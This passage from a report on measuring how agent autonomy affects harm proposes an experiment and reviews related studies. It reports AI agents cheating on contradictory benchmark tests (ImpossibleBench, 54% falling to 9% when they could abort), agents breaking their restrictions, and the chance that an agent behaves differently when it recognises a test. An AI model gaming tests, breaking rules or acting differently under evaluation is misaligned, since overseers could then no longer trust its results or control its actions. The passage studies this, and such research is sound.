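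Comparison with the human baseline shows whether using an agent reduces harm, which is separate from the effect of autonomy. If agents did $2 of harm per job with frequent checks and $10 with rare checks, and people did $12 without an agent, autonomy would raise the agent's risk fivefold, but the shop would still be better off than it was without the agent. Critics and defenders of autonomy could both cite this result accurately.

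Such an experiment would have to be large. If 1% of runs caused harm with frequent checks, it would take about 2,300 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. If only one run in 1,000 caused harm, it would take about 23,500. The experiment could therefore measure ordinary losses but not rare disasters. Its findings would apply only to similar jobs, and an agent that recognised the replica as a test might behave differently in a real shop.

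### Studies that come close

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used much of this design. The researchers randomly assigned 450 people to nine versions of an agent that took part in a group chat on their behalf, for example to plan a family holiday. All nine versions used the same model. At the lowest level of autonomy, the participant approved every message. At the middle level, the agent asked for approval only when another model detected sensitive information. At the highest level, the agent sent every message without asking. The researchers separately varied whether the agent could use all of the participant's personal information, only the parts the participant was willing to share, or none.

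Access had a clearer effect than autonomy on how people felt. Participants worried less about privacy when the agent had no personal information, and the estimated effect was more than twice that of having the agent ask for approval only on sensitive messages instead of every message. Full autonomy made no significant difference to participants' worry, trust or willingness to use the agent, compared with approving every message. Participants whose agent asked only about sensitive messages felt more in control than those who approved every message, and were better at noticing when the agent had revealed something private.

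The last result fits the evidence that people pay closer attention when an agent interrupts them less often. But the study mainly measured feelings, and its only measure close to harm was whether participants spotted a leak, so it can't show which version would have leaked the most in real use.

ImpossibleBench also comes close to isolating the effect of autonomy, by changing whether an agent can hand a task back. Its programming tasks contain tests that contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. According to Bouke, letting agents abort and flag the task for a person reduced cheating from 54% to 9%. Nobody approved the agents' steps, so the drop suggests that an agent may break fewer rules simply because it has a permitted way to stop. But the benchmark measured cheating on a test rather than damage, and it did not record how often agents used the option.

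Other experiments have varied one relevant condition while holding the rest constant. The gambling study changed whether a model could choose its own bets, and Ying and colleagues changed whether agents could still see their restrictions and had a way to break them. But they gave every model the same interaction budget, so they did not vary the length of unsupervised work, as a test of autonomy would need to.

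Companies that sell agents are in the best position to go further, because they already change their products' default settings. A developer planning to reduce approval prompts could first do so for a randomly chosen half of its customers, then compare reversals, complaints and losses per completed task between the two halves for a few months. Customers could still change the setting themselves, so the developer should compare the halves as originally assigned. Otherwise, the comparison would again reflect which customers choose to let an agent work alone.
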